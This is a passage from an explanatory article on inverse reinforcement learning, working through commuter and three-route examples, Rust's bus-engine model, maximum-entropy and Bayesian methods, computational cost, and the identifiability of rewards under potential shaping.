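# Inverse reinforcement learning when the reward was not designed by hand

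## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and which rewards are not designed by hand?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from their behaviour. The input is a record of behaviour, such as a driver's trips or an animal's path through a maze. The person, animal or machine behind the record is the demonstrator, and each recorded sequence is a demonstration. The output is a reward function, which is a rule that gives a number to each situation or action. The function is chosen so that anyone pursuing a high total would behave roughly as the record shows. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a given reward as it can. IRL is called inverse because it works backwards from behaviour to the reward.

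Researchers have mostly tested these methods on rewards they wrote themselves, because they then know the right answer. But the methods would be useful in cases where nobody has written down the reward, such as what a commuter wants from a route.

### A commuter as a Markov decision process

Nearly all work on IRL describes behaviour as a Markov decision process. For a commuter driving to work, the *state* at any moment might be the junction she has reached and the traffic around it. Her *actions* are the roads she can turn into. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. For example, if she joins the motorway, she may have a four in five chance of finding it clear and a one in five chance of finding it jammed. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how she got there.

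The reward function r(s, a) gives a number to taking action a in state s. A *discount factor* β, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further ahead, so that the total she pursues, averaged over chance, is

r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Her *policy* is the rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Discounting matters little over a half-hour drive but a good deal to someone deciding whether to replace an engine that should last five years.

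Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes when clear and 50 when jammed, averaging 26, and has a £2 toll, while the back road always takes 30 minutes and is free. Suppose also that her reward is minus the minutes taken, minus a weight w for every pound spent. The motorway is then worth −26 − 2w to her on average and the back road −30, so she should take the motorway if w is below 2, meaning that a pound matters less to her than two minutes. With many junctions the calculation is longer, because the value of a turn includes the value of wherever it leads. Bellman's equation accounts for this by setting the value of a state to the highest sum, across the available actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted average value of the next state.

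### The inverse problem, and the option of just copying

Suppose an observer knows the roads, the times and the toll, but not w, and sees her take the back road. If she always picks the best action, he can conclude only that w is at least 2, so it could be 3 or 300.

The observer will also notice that the commuter doesn't do the same thing every day. An ideal optimiser with a fixed reward would always choose the same action in the same state, except when actions tie exactly. Most methods therefore assume a *soft-optimal* demonstrator, who chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability instead of always choosing the best. Her choice is nearly random when the actions are close in value and nearly certain when they are far apart. If the commuter takes the back road on three mornings out of four, the odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a difference in value of about 1.1 units of noise.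 If the observer sets the unit of noise at one minute, w is about 2.55. Her inconsistency lets him estimate w instead of only bounding it, but only because he assumed both the shape and the size of the noise.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two explanations of that noise. In the economists' version, the commuter picks her best option every morning, but she knows things the observer doesn't, such as a warning about roadworks. In the machine-learning version, she values variety in her choices for its own sake. Under standard assumptions the two versions give identical choice probabilities, so the observer can't tell from her choices which one is correct.

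One could also skip the reward. *Behavioural cloning* uses supervised learning to predict the action from the state, without assuming that the demonstrator is good at getting what she wants. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) borrows terms from economics to distinguish a cloned policy, which is a "descriptive" model that captures behaviour as it is, from a "normative" model, which specifies what would be optimal under some utility function. The cloned policy may well be better for predicting the commuter's route tomorrow.

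One argument for learning the reward instead of copying behaviour is that the reward can be used to predict behaviour when conditions change. If the toll has always been £2 and then doubles, the record holds no example to copy, but an observer who knows w can redo the sum. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that past behaviour offers almost no guide to what people would do at a lower rate. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax in 2022 and then computed what those preferences implied under other rates. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* adds a second argument, using chess as its example, that imitation ties a system to what people already know how to do. A program that copies strong players might get slightly past them by combining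 their best moves, but it would need something like a reward to maximise in order to invent new strategies.

Both arguments assume that the recovered reward is at least approximately correct. Rawat and Rust warn that a reward that mixes a driver's preferences with the traffic she drove in can fail in new surroundings, just as a clone would.

### Where the idea came from

Control engineers were the first to study this problem. Kalaba and Bellman (1963) posed one version in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*. A year later, Rudolf Kalman asked when a controller that responds in proportion to the state of a linear system is optimal for some quadratic cost. Engineers soon asked the same question about human operators at manual controls, whose costs nobody had specified.

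In economics, the standard starting point is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher either kept the engine or replaced it. As an engine aged, it cost more to run and became more likely to break down in service. Rust remarked that operations researchers normally start from an objective and derive the best replacement strategy, while he was solving the "inverse" problem of inferring the objective from the replacements.

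Machine learning took up the question over a decade later. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and noted that a large set of rewards will usually fit the same behaviour. Their scientific aim was to find the reward that animals and people learn from, since reinforcement learning might be a model of how they learn. Bee foraging and birdsong are the examples in lecture slides from McGill University (2024). Their practical aim was to build an agent that behaves well in a domain where a good reward is hard to write. Driving is the usual example, since a driver trades off speed, distance and comfort without stating how much each matters.

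Ramachandran and Amir distinguish cases where knowing the reward is a goal in itself from cases where it is only a means to a good policy. An engineer can accept a wrong reward if it makes a car drive well, but a biologist who wants to know what a bee is trying to achieve needs the correct one.

A later aim of IRL comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes IRL, in its most general form, as a way to learn representations of human preferences from raw observations of behaviour. Behaviour is useful for this because it is more plentiful than people's own reports of their preferences. But the method needs a model of how preferences turn into behaviour, and *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* emphasises that any such model of human beings will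 be partly wrong. This aim is also the most demanding, because the recovered reward is meant for a system that will pursue it hard, possibly in situations no demonstrator ever faced.

### Designed, learned and undesigned rewards

How much a successful test of IRL means depends on where the demonstrator's reward came from.

With a **designed reward**, researchers write the reward, compute or train a policy for it, record the resulting behaviour and check whether the method recovers the reward from that behaviour. Zurcher's problem has become a standard test of this kind. The software package econirl (2026) simulates 500 buses over 80 periods with an operating cost of 0.01 and a replacement cost of 2.0, then gives every method the same records so that each estimate can be compared with the true values. This is the cleanest test available, and failing it counts heavily against a method. Researchers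 can also violate one assumption at a time and measure how much the estimates worsen.

A test in simulation cannot show whether a method's assumptions hold elsewhere, because the simulated demonstrator usually chooses exactly as the method assumes and the reward contains only the features the method looks for. Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel and colleagues also argue, in *Inverse Reward Design*, that a written reward is only evidence of what its designer wants, because designers write with particular situations in mind and overlook others. A method that recovers the written reward exactly may therefore still miss what the designer wants.

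A **learned reward** is computed by a trained model instead of a rule that someone wrote. The main example is the reward model used in training chatbots. Developers collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better, train a neural network to score answers based on those judgements, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The network's scoring rule is far too complicated to write by hand, but anyone who has the network can use it to score an answer. A researcher can therefore infer a reward from the language model's text and compare it with the real one, answer by answer, without the suspicion that the real reward was simple because a researcher had to think of it. The result doesn't settle much about people, though, because developers know what reward they trained the language model on and how, whereas a researcher studying a commuter has to guess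 both her reward and how it leads to her behaviour.

With an **undesigned reward**, such as Zurcher's, there is nothing to compare the estimate with. Rust had maintenance records for 162 buses, covering up to ten years, and fitted his model to 104 of them. The estimates were in units of noise, like the commuter's w, and he converted them into dollars using the actual cost of an engine replacement. The model estimated that Zurcher perceived monthly running costs as rising by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the engine for the newer buses, and by $1.70 for an older group. This would explain why he replaced the newer buses' engines earlier even though each replacement cost about 25 per cent more. But no file in Madison contains the true figure, and "perceived" costs include Zurcher's sense of how much goodwill a stranded bus loses, which he may never have put a number on.

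*Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?* later reran Rust's estimates and his tests of whether Zurcher looked ahead or considered only the current month's costs. After resolving discrepancies in how the data had been processed, it found modest differences in the estimates and essentially the same test results. This supports Rust's calculations but doesn't establish whether Zurcher had those costs in mind.

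When nobody designed the reward, researchers can check only the behaviour that follows from it. They can hold back part of the record and predict it. They can run a *retraining test*, in which they train a new policy from scratch on the recovered reward and see whether it acts like the demonstrator. They can also forecast what the demonstrator will do once conditions change, then wait to see whether the forecast was right. This last test is by far the hardest to pass by accident. Fit to the existing record is weak evidence by comparison. For example, Rust tried linear, quadratic, square-root and other cost curves, and with 8,156 monthly observations his specification test could not reject any that he managed to fit. He chose the linear and square-root versions partly because they were simple and consistent with what he knew of the job.

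When the reward was neither designed nor learned, there is also a prior question of whether the demonstrator is pursuing any stable reward. Rust treated the existence of such a reward as a hypothesis to test, but much later work assumes it.

*Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning for collective animal movement* (2022) first applied its method to a simulated swarm with designed costs and recovered those costs. It then applied the method to captive guppies, whose reward nobody designed, and found that they value moving together more than heading for shelter. The simulation gives some reason to trust the guppy result, but how much depends on whether guppies choose their movements the way the simulated particles did, which the simulation cannot test.

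### Rich rewards and chosen features

A reward that nobody wrote is not necessarily complicated, and even a complicated reward recovered by the method may not capture what matters, though these three claims are easy to confuse.

Nobody designed Zurcher's reward, but the main version of the reward that Rust fitted has only two unknown numbers, a replacement cost and the rate at which running costs rise with mileage. Mileage is the only *feature*, meaning a measurable property of the state or action on which the reward may depend. Rust chose it, knowing that it left things out. Zurcher replaced engines at anything from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, far too wide a range for mileage alone to explain, and Rust attributed the rest to information that Zurcher had and he did not. The model treats all of that information as noise. The omission is worse in the commuter's case. If she avoids the motorway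 because lorries frighten her, and the observer has listed only minutes and pounds as features, her fear will appear in his results as an exaggerated dislike of tolls.

Adding parameters does not by itself fix this. Rust also fitted a version in which running costs could be any function of mileage, with 90 free parameters instead of one. This reward was much more flexible, but it still depended only on mileage.

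Early work in machine learning divided the task in the same way. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng chose driving as an example because it is hard to write down how a driver trades off competing goals. They assumed that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features, so their method finds the weights for a list of features that a person has supplied. When such a method succeeds on real drivers, it shows that some weighting of those features reproduces the driving. That is useful, but it doesn't establish what drivers care about.

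Researchers have since fitted larger rewards and relied less on features chosen by hand. Rawat and Rust single out work on Google Maps by Barnes and colleagues, who in 2024 fitted a route reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust also describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialised fiction. In that study, a neural network computes the reward from the text of the chapters, so nobody has to specify in advance which qualities of a chapter keep people reading.

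Even there, the researchers decided quite a lot. They modeled the readers' choices as continuing or leaving, and set the payoff of leaving to zero to anchor the other numbers. *IRL in General Environments* points out that papers often don't specify how to turn raw observations into a record of the actions a person took and the available actions they didn't take. This seems harmless for a commuter, since the map lists the turns. It is much less clear which options to list for someone's whole day, and a method can only attribute preferences to people between options that somebody has listed.

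## How is a reward fitted to observed behaviour?

The classical methods start once someone has listed the features. They take the reward to be a weighted sum of those features, r(s, a) = θ₁f₁(s, a) + θ₂f₂(s, a) + …, so that only the weights θ are unknown. (Newer methods replace the list with a neural network but keep much of the same machinery.)

Suppose three routes lead from a village to a town, and an observer has a record of which ones drivers take.

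| Route | Minutes | Unpaved km | Share of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 20 | 0 | 70% |
| Farm track | 15 | 3 | 25% |
| Ring road | 25 | 0 | 5% |

The features are minutes and unpaved kilometres. The average trip takes 19 minutes and covers 0.75 km of unpaved road.

If all the drivers had the same reward and always took the best route, the observer could learn nothing from this record. Drivers took all three routes, so the routes would have to be equally good. The main road and the ring road differ only in minutes, so the weight on minutes would have to be zero. For the farm track to be equally good, the weight on unpaved road would have to be zero too. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. A useful method needs a way to avoid that answer.

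### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and tried to match the demonstrator's expected feature totals rather than find the right weights. A policy's expected total reward is then the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals, so two policies with equal totals have equal expected rewards, whatever the weights are. If a learner's totals are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its expected reward is also within ε of the demonstrator's, provided the absolute values of the true weights add up to no more than 1.

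Their algorithm builds a collection of policies in rounds. In each round, it finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator a margin above ε.

In the three-route example, suppose the collection starts with a policy that picks a route at random, averaging 20 minutes and 1 km unpaved. The drivers outscore this policy by the largest margin when the weights are in the ratio −1 per minute to −0.25 per kilometre. The farm track is the best route under those weights, so the policy of always taking it is added to the collection. The weights that now separate the drivers from both policies are in the ratio −2 per minute to −5 per kilometre, which makes the main road best. Once the policy of always taking the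 main road is added, the algorithm can stop, because a mixture of the three policies (random 15 per cent of the time, farm track 20 per cent, main road 65 per cent) exactly matches the drivers' totals.

The last weights imply that a kilometre of unpaved road is as bad as 2.5 extra minutes. This figure isn't an estimate of what drivers want, and a different starting policy would have changed it. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies found so far, which seems right. Abbeel and Ng say that their guarantee depends only on matching the totals, not on recovering the reward.

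Abbeel and Ng tried the method in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies imitated all five. The weights mostly made sense too. For example, a collision had a weight of about −0.08 for the careful style and +0.23 for the destructive one. Nobody had written down a reward for any style, so they could not score the policies against a true reward.

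Two minutes is far less data than their theory needs. With the simulator's 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula requires about 19,000 demonstrations to guarantee a shortfall of at most a tenth of the largest possible total. The formula covers the worst case, and the simulator was evidently much easier than that.

### Making the demonstrator win by a margin

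Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, look for a single set of weights. They require the demonstrated route to beat every alternative, and by more when the alternative is further from what the demonstrator did:

θ·f(demonstrated) + slack ≥ θ·f(alternative) + loss(alternative)

Here f is a route's feature totals, and the loss might be the number of places the alternative visits that the demonstrator did not. The all-zero reward fails this test because it scores every route equally. The slack lets a demonstration fail the test in exchange for a penalty. The method minimises the sum of these penalties plus a penalty on large weights, since otherwise it could meet any margin by scaling the weights up.

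To improve the weights, the program uses a planner to find the route with the highest sum of reward and loss, which is typically a wrong route that scores well under the current weights. It then adjusts the weights to favour the features of the demonstrated route over those of the planner's route. It can also keep the weights within constraints set in advance, for instance that the penalty for crossing one kind of ground must be at least twice the penalty for another.

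In the three-route example, the drivers disagree, so no weights can make all of their choices optimal. Suppose any wrong route has a loss of 1, slack is penalised in proportion to its size, and the penalty on large weights is negligible. The best weights are then −0.2 per minute and −0.67 per unpaved kilometre, which make the main road win by exactly 1. Once there is a clear majority, the weights do not depend on how often drivers choose each route. They would be the same whether 55 or 95 per cent of drivers took the main road.

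This matters little when an engineer draws the path a robot should take, which is the setting Ratliff and colleagues had in mind, but it matters much more for records of real behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues object that the method has trouble whenever no single reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They expect this to happen often, because either people are imperfect or the planner leaves out something that influenced them.

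### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), keep many candidate rewards instead of choosing one. They start with a prior probability for each possible reward and update it on the demonstrations. For this they need to know how likely a reward R makes an observed action, and they assume

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a; R))

Here Q*(s, a; R) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The number α is how much the observer trusts her to choose well. When α is zero, her actions carry no information, and as α grows, she approaches a perfect optimiser. The posterior probability of R is proportional to the prior times the product of the probabilities of all the observed actions.

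The prior expresses what the observer already knows about the reward. A Laplacian prior, which peaks sharply at zero, suits a problem where most states probably carry almost no reward. If only a few states are goals, a prior with peaks at both ends of the range fits better.

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ramachandran and Amir) infers a probability distribution over rewards, which shows the uncertainty that remains when the data fit more than one reward. In its opening example, a high reward in any one of three states would explain the same policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for the average reward has the smallest expected loss across the distribution, so someone who needs a single policy can use that one.

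Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's original algorithm from 2000 returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known. Choi and Kim (2011) show that most earlier IRL algorithms also find the most probable reward in a Bayesian model. An observer who uses one of those algorithms has therefore implicitly chosen a prior.

The likelihood uses Q*, the expected return from an action if all later actions are optimal. The demonstrator in this model may therefore make a mistake now, but she plans as if she will make none later. Rawat and Rust interpret this as treating random choice as a failure to optimise.

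### Maximum entropy, and a fit to the three routes

Many distributions over routes usually match the observed feature totals. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, which is largest when all the options are equally likely. They reasoned that any other matching distribution would favour particular routes in ways the features don't imply. In the chosen distribution, each route's probability is proportional to exp(θ·f), where f is the route's feature totals. The weights θ enter the calculation only as multipliers that enforce the match, but they act exactly as reward weights would.

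Their 2008 version works properly only when the outcome of each action is certain. The commuter's motorway averages 26 minutes, counting the one day in five when it is jammed. With one unit of noise per minute and the toll left out, the 2008 formula values the motorway like a road that always takes 20.2 minutes, so the jams barely affect the result. Rawat and Rust call this a risk-seeking bias. It arises because the entropy of whole journeys includes the randomness of the traffic, as if the driver had some control over it. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced this entropy with *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's own choices, given what has happened so far.

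The demonstrator is then soft-optimal, and three equations describe her:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first equation sums over next states s′, and the second sums over actions. Together they form the *soft Bellman equation*, which differs from the standard Bellman equation only in that V(s) is a smoothed maximum, which exceeds the true maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The third equation is the *softmax policy*. In this model, unlike the Bayesian model with Q*, the demonstrator expects to keep choosing in the same noisy way.

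The weights that match the totals are also the weights that make the observed choices most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood, meaning the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability fastest, is

observed feature totals − feature totals predicted by the current weights

If the drivers cover less unpaved road than the current weights predict, the weight on unpaved road has to fall. Fitting repeats three stages until the predictions match the drivers' behaviour.

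To run them on the three routes, suppose the farm track leaves from the village, while the main road and the ring road share their first stretch and then fork. The trip is short, so we can ignore discounting. Both weights start at zero.

1. **Backward pass.** This solves the soft Bellman equation from the destination backwards. The town is worth 0. The fork offers two ways on, each worth 0, so its value is log 2, or 0.69. In the village the farm track is worth 0 and the road to the fork 0.69, and the softmax policy sends a third of drivers down the track and two thirds to the fork.
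2. **Forward pass.** This starts all the drivers in the village and moves them along according to that policy. Those who reach the fork split evenly, so each route carries a third of the traffic. The predicted averages are 20 minutes and 1 km.
3. **Update.** The observed averages are 19 minutes and 0.75 km, so the gradient is (−1, −0.25). The program adds a small multiple of it to the weights.

With a step size of 0.1, the weights become −0.1 per minute and −0.025 per kilometre of unpaved road. The next two passes predict that 49 per cent of drivers take the farm track, because it is the fastest route and the penalty on unpaved road is still tiny. Predicted trips are now too short, at 18.5 minutes, and include too much unpaved road, at 1.46 km. The new gradient is about (0.47, −0.71), so the second update removes almost half of the penalty on minutes and roughly quadruples the penalty on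 unpaved road. The log-likelihood has a single peak, so the weights will reach it from any starting point if the steps are small enough.

In an example this small, the weights also follow directly from the shares. Fourteen times as many drivers take the main road as the ring road, so the two routes differ in value by log 14, or 2.64. The ring road takes five minutes longer, so each minute has a weight of −0.53. The main road is 2.8 times as popular as the farm track, so its value is 1.03 higher. The track is five minutes faster, which adds 2.64 to its value, so its three unpaved kilometres must lower its value by 3.67. That gives each unpaved kilometre a weight of −1.22. Drivers therefore treat a kilometre of unpaved road as equivalent to about 2.3 extra minutes of driving, the ratio of the two weights.

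These weights reproduce the 70, 25 and 5 per cent exactly, but that is no evidence for the model, because two weights can fit almost any two ratios. A fourth route would provide a test.

The start of the calculation also shows why it matters whether the demonstrator expects her own noise. With Q* in place of the soft values, the fork would be worth 0 instead of 0.69. Half the drivers would take the farm track and a quarter would take each of the other roads, even though all three routes have the same reward. Ziebart and colleagues use a similar three-path example to criticise the Bayesian model. Because the model divides probability among the options at each junction separately, a route through junctions with many branches becomes less probable, and the route with the highest reward may not be the most probable.

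### The same model as Rust's

Economists call models like Rust's bus-engine model *dynamic discrete choice* models. Kang (2026) proves in a few steps, in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, that they give the same choice probabilities as the machine-learning version.

In Rust's model, the driver takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) stands for everything about that action that she knows and the observer doesn't. ε(a) has a Gumbel distribution, shifted so that its average is zero. Before the shift, the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The highest total is below x only if the totals for all the actions are, so these probabilities multiply. The product is another Gumbel distribution, moved up by log Σ exp Q(s, a), which is therefore the average value of the best action. The softmax formula gives the probability that a particular action is the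 best one.

In the maximum entropy model there is no ε. The driver chooses a set of probabilities q(a) to maximise

Σ q(a) Q(s, a) − Σ q(a) log q(a)

which is her expected value plus a bonus for entropy. At the maximum, log q(a) equals Q(s, a) plus a constant, which is softmax again. Putting those probabilities back into the formula gives a value of log Σ exp Q(s, a).

Both models therefore lead to the same soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution. If the scale of the hidden influences equals the strength of the bonus, the same reward and discount factor produce the same policy and the same distribution of records in both models.

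Rawat and Rust explain what the entropy bonus corresponds to in the economists' version. A driver tends to choose a road on days when its hidden influence is favourable. Over the days when she chooses it, that influence averages −log π(a | s). For the ring road this is −log 0.05, or 3.0, which equals 5.7 minutes at 0.53 per minute. In the economists' reading, people who take the ring road typically have a reason worth nearly six minutes, such as an errand on the way. For the main road the figure is only 0.7 minutes. The average over all drivers is 1.4 minutes, which is the entropy of their choices converted into time. In the machine-learning reading, the same 1.4 minutes is what the drivers gain from varying their route.

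Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own choices, and for commuters the errand does seem the more likely explanation. They also mention a third interpretation, by Matejka and McKay (2015), in which people must make an effort to find out how good their options are, and entropy measures that effort. This also leads to softmax probabilities, but so far only for a single decision, not a sequence.

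The choice between these readings affects how a machine trained on the recovered reward should behave. A faithful machine should take the ring road one trip in twenty if drivers like variety, but never if the drivers had errands and the machine has none.

The economists' version also has weak points. It assumes that the hidden influences are drawn afresh each time, but roadworks last for weeks. It also assumes that these influences are independent across options. Suppose the council opens a second farm track next to the first, of the same length and surface. Under either reading, the fitted model predicts that the two tracks together will attract 40 per cent of drivers instead of 25, although the new one offers nothing that the old one didn't. Rawat and Rust call both the Gumbel distribution and the fresh draws restrictive, and say that economists adopted them largely because they keep the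 computation manageable.

### Why planning dominates the cost

The program computes the observed feature totals only once, but the predicted totals depend on the policy, which depends on the weights. A small change to the weight on unpaved road alters the value of every junction from which an unpaved road can be reached, so the program has to solve the whole planning problem again before it can adjust the weights again.

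All four methods solve a planning problem repeatedly. Abbeel and Ng run a reinforcement learning algorithm in every round, and Ratliff and colleagues call a route planner at every update. Ramachandran and Amir must compute Q* for each reward they consider, which they call "an expensive operation". In Rust's procedure, an outer loop adjusts the parameters and an inner loop solves the Bellman equation for each trial value.

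In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) estimate that the number of steps in each update of a maximum entropy method is roughly the number of states times the number of actions times the length of a demonstration. This is manageable for a small grid, but the road network that Ziebart and colleagues used to study taxi drivers had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible turns. If trips last a hundred segments, one backward pass takes about 90 million elementary steps. Each destination is also a separate planning problem, so a thousand destinations and a hundred updates would take nine trillion steps. Ziebart and colleagues reduced the computation by considering only a limited set of reasonably good paths.

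Uncertain outcomes increase the computation required. If any state can lead to any other, a single sweep through the Bellman equation takes a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by the discount factor β, so cutting the error a thousandfold takes about 66 sweeps when β is 0.9 and nearly 700 when it is 0.99. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them, so six variables with ten levels each make a million states. These calculations also assume that the observer knows the dynamics.

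Some methods require less planning. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler changes the candidate reward only slightly at each step, then checks whether the previous best policy is still best. If it isn't, a few rounds of adjustment are usually enough to find the new best policy. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead proposes values for the actions and computes the reward they imply, which is much easier than computing values from a reward.

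In 1993, the economists Hotz and Miller had found a more drastic shortcut, which was to estimate the demonstrator's policy directly from the record. An observer can estimate how often drivers turn left at each junction, and use those frequencies to work out the feature totals that follow from each turn. As Rawat and Rust explain, when the reward is a weighted sum of K features, this requires solving only K + 1 systems of linear equations, once at the start. Fitting the weights afterwards requires no further planning. However, the weights are less precise, because the estimated frequencies are noisy and the noise carries over into the weights. If only three drivers in the record ever reached a junction, the observed frequencies are an unreliable estimate of what drivers there usually do.

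## How much of a reward can behaviour reveal?

The three-route example had a unique answer because the observer had decided in advance that only minutes and unpaved kilometres could matter. Suppose he drops that restriction and lets the reward be any number for any action in any state. Suppose also that he has unlimited records, that he knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the size of the noise, and that the demonstrator really is soft-optimal. A reward is *identifiable* if such data would single it out, apart from changes that make no difference. Even under these conditions, the reward is not identifiable without further assumptions.

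### One free number per state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use a counting argument to explain why behaviour does not fully determine the reward. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward consists of |S||A| numbers. The observer can find the policy from the record of behaviour, but the action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy contains only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. This leaves |S| free numbers in the reward, one per state. On a map with 1,000 junctions and three exits from each, the observer has 2,000 independent numbers from which to infer 3,000 rewards, and recording more trips does not increase the 2,000.

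The free numbers are the values of the states. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation and the softmax policy gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − β E[V(s′)]

where E averages over the next state s′. The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues prove that he can put in any numbers he likes for V and the resulting reward will produce exactly the observed policy. With this reward, Q(s, a) equals log π(a | s) + V(s). Because the probabilities add up to one, log Σ exp Q(s, a) is then V(s). The invented values therefore satisfy the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution, and the softmax policy that goes with them is π. From behaviour, the observer can work out how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how much of the difference comes immediately and how much comes later.

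The simplest choice is V = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward log π(a | s). For the commuter who takes the back road on three mornings out of four, this *log-policy reward* is −0.29 for the back road and −1.39 for the motorway. It fits her choices perfectly, but the log-policy reward of someone who chose roads at random would fit that person's choices just as well. It also explains nothing, because it only restates as a reward the policy that behavioural cloning would learn. V = 0 solves the soft Bellman equation for this reward under any dynamics, so under this reward she would keep choosing with the same probabilities even if the motorway were jammed every day.

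The log-policy reward doesn't depend on the discount factor β either. Someone who cares only about the present could therefore behave exactly like a patient planner with a different reward. Rust could test whether Zurcher looked ahead, but only because Rust had assumed simple cost curves. With an unrestricted reward, no record of engine replacements could have settled the question.

### Potential shaping

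Suppose two observers choose different values, V and V′, for the same demonstrator. If h(s) = V(s) − V′(s), their rewards differ by

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s)

This change is called *potential shaping*, and h is the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999. The demonstrator loses h(s) when she leaves state s and gains the discounted potential of the next state. Over a whole trip the intermediate terms cancel on average, so her expected total reward changes only by −h(start), which her choices cannot affect.

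Suppose a trip has a discount factor of 0.9. At the start, turning left gives a reward of 1 and leads to a place L, while turning right gives 0 and leads to a place R. L and R each give a reward of 0 and end the trip. If h(L) is −2 and h is 0 everywhere else, the reward for turning left becomes 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and the reward at L becomes 0 − (−2) = 2.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
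| Turning left | 1 | −0.8 |
| Turning right | 0 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 0 |
| Total for left | 1 | −0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 1 |
| Total for right | 0 | 0 |
| Total for left if L and R swap places | 1 | −0.8 |
| Total for right if L and R swap places | 0 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

A soft-optimal demonstrator turns left 73 per cent of the time with either the true reward or the shaped one, so the observer cannot tell whether the demonstrator likes turning left or dislikes it but puts up with it to reach L. If the two destinations swap places, a demonstrator with the true reward still turns left 73 per cent of the time, but one with the shaped reward does so only 7 per cent of the time.

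### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask whether data narrow down the reward enough for a particular use. They group all the rewards that would have produced the same data. The data are good enough for a use if all the rewards in a group lead to the same result in that use. By this standard, potential shaping is harmless to an engineer who wants a good policy for the same roads, because it does not change which policies are best under the original dynamics.

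The same approach can rank kinds of data by how much they leave open about the reward. The behaviour of a demonstrator who always picks the best action leaves more open than almost any other source. People's noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour leave the least open, because they fix the reward of every possible step. In the example, the observer could ask whether the demonstrator would rather have L on its own or nothing. She would be indifferent under the true reward, but would nearly always choose L under the shaped reward. However, this depends on her making mistakes in exactly the way the model assumes.

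An economist forecasting the effect of a new policy needs to know more about the reward than an engineer predicting driving on unchanged roads, but may not need to know it exactly. In *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) ask which forecasts are the same for every reward that fits the data.

The left-right trip has examples of both kinds. If someone adds 1 to the reward for turning left, the total for left becomes 2 with either reward, so both predict that the demonstrator turns left 88 per cent of the time. If someone instead doubles the reward for turning left, the true reward rises from 1 to 2, and the correct prediction is again 88 per cent. But the shaped reward falls from −0.8 to −1.6, which makes the total for left only 0.2 and the prediction 55 per cent.

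The first forecast still holds because a known addition to the reward leaves the shaping terms unchanged, so they still cancel. They also cancel if someone removes an option, since the remaining options keep their terms. An observer can therefore forecast what the commuter will do if the council closes a road. He can also forecast her response to a higher toll, provided he knows how much a pound matters to her. But he cannot generally forecast her response if the council makes jams rarer, because that changes where her actions lead.

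### Fixing part of the reward in advance

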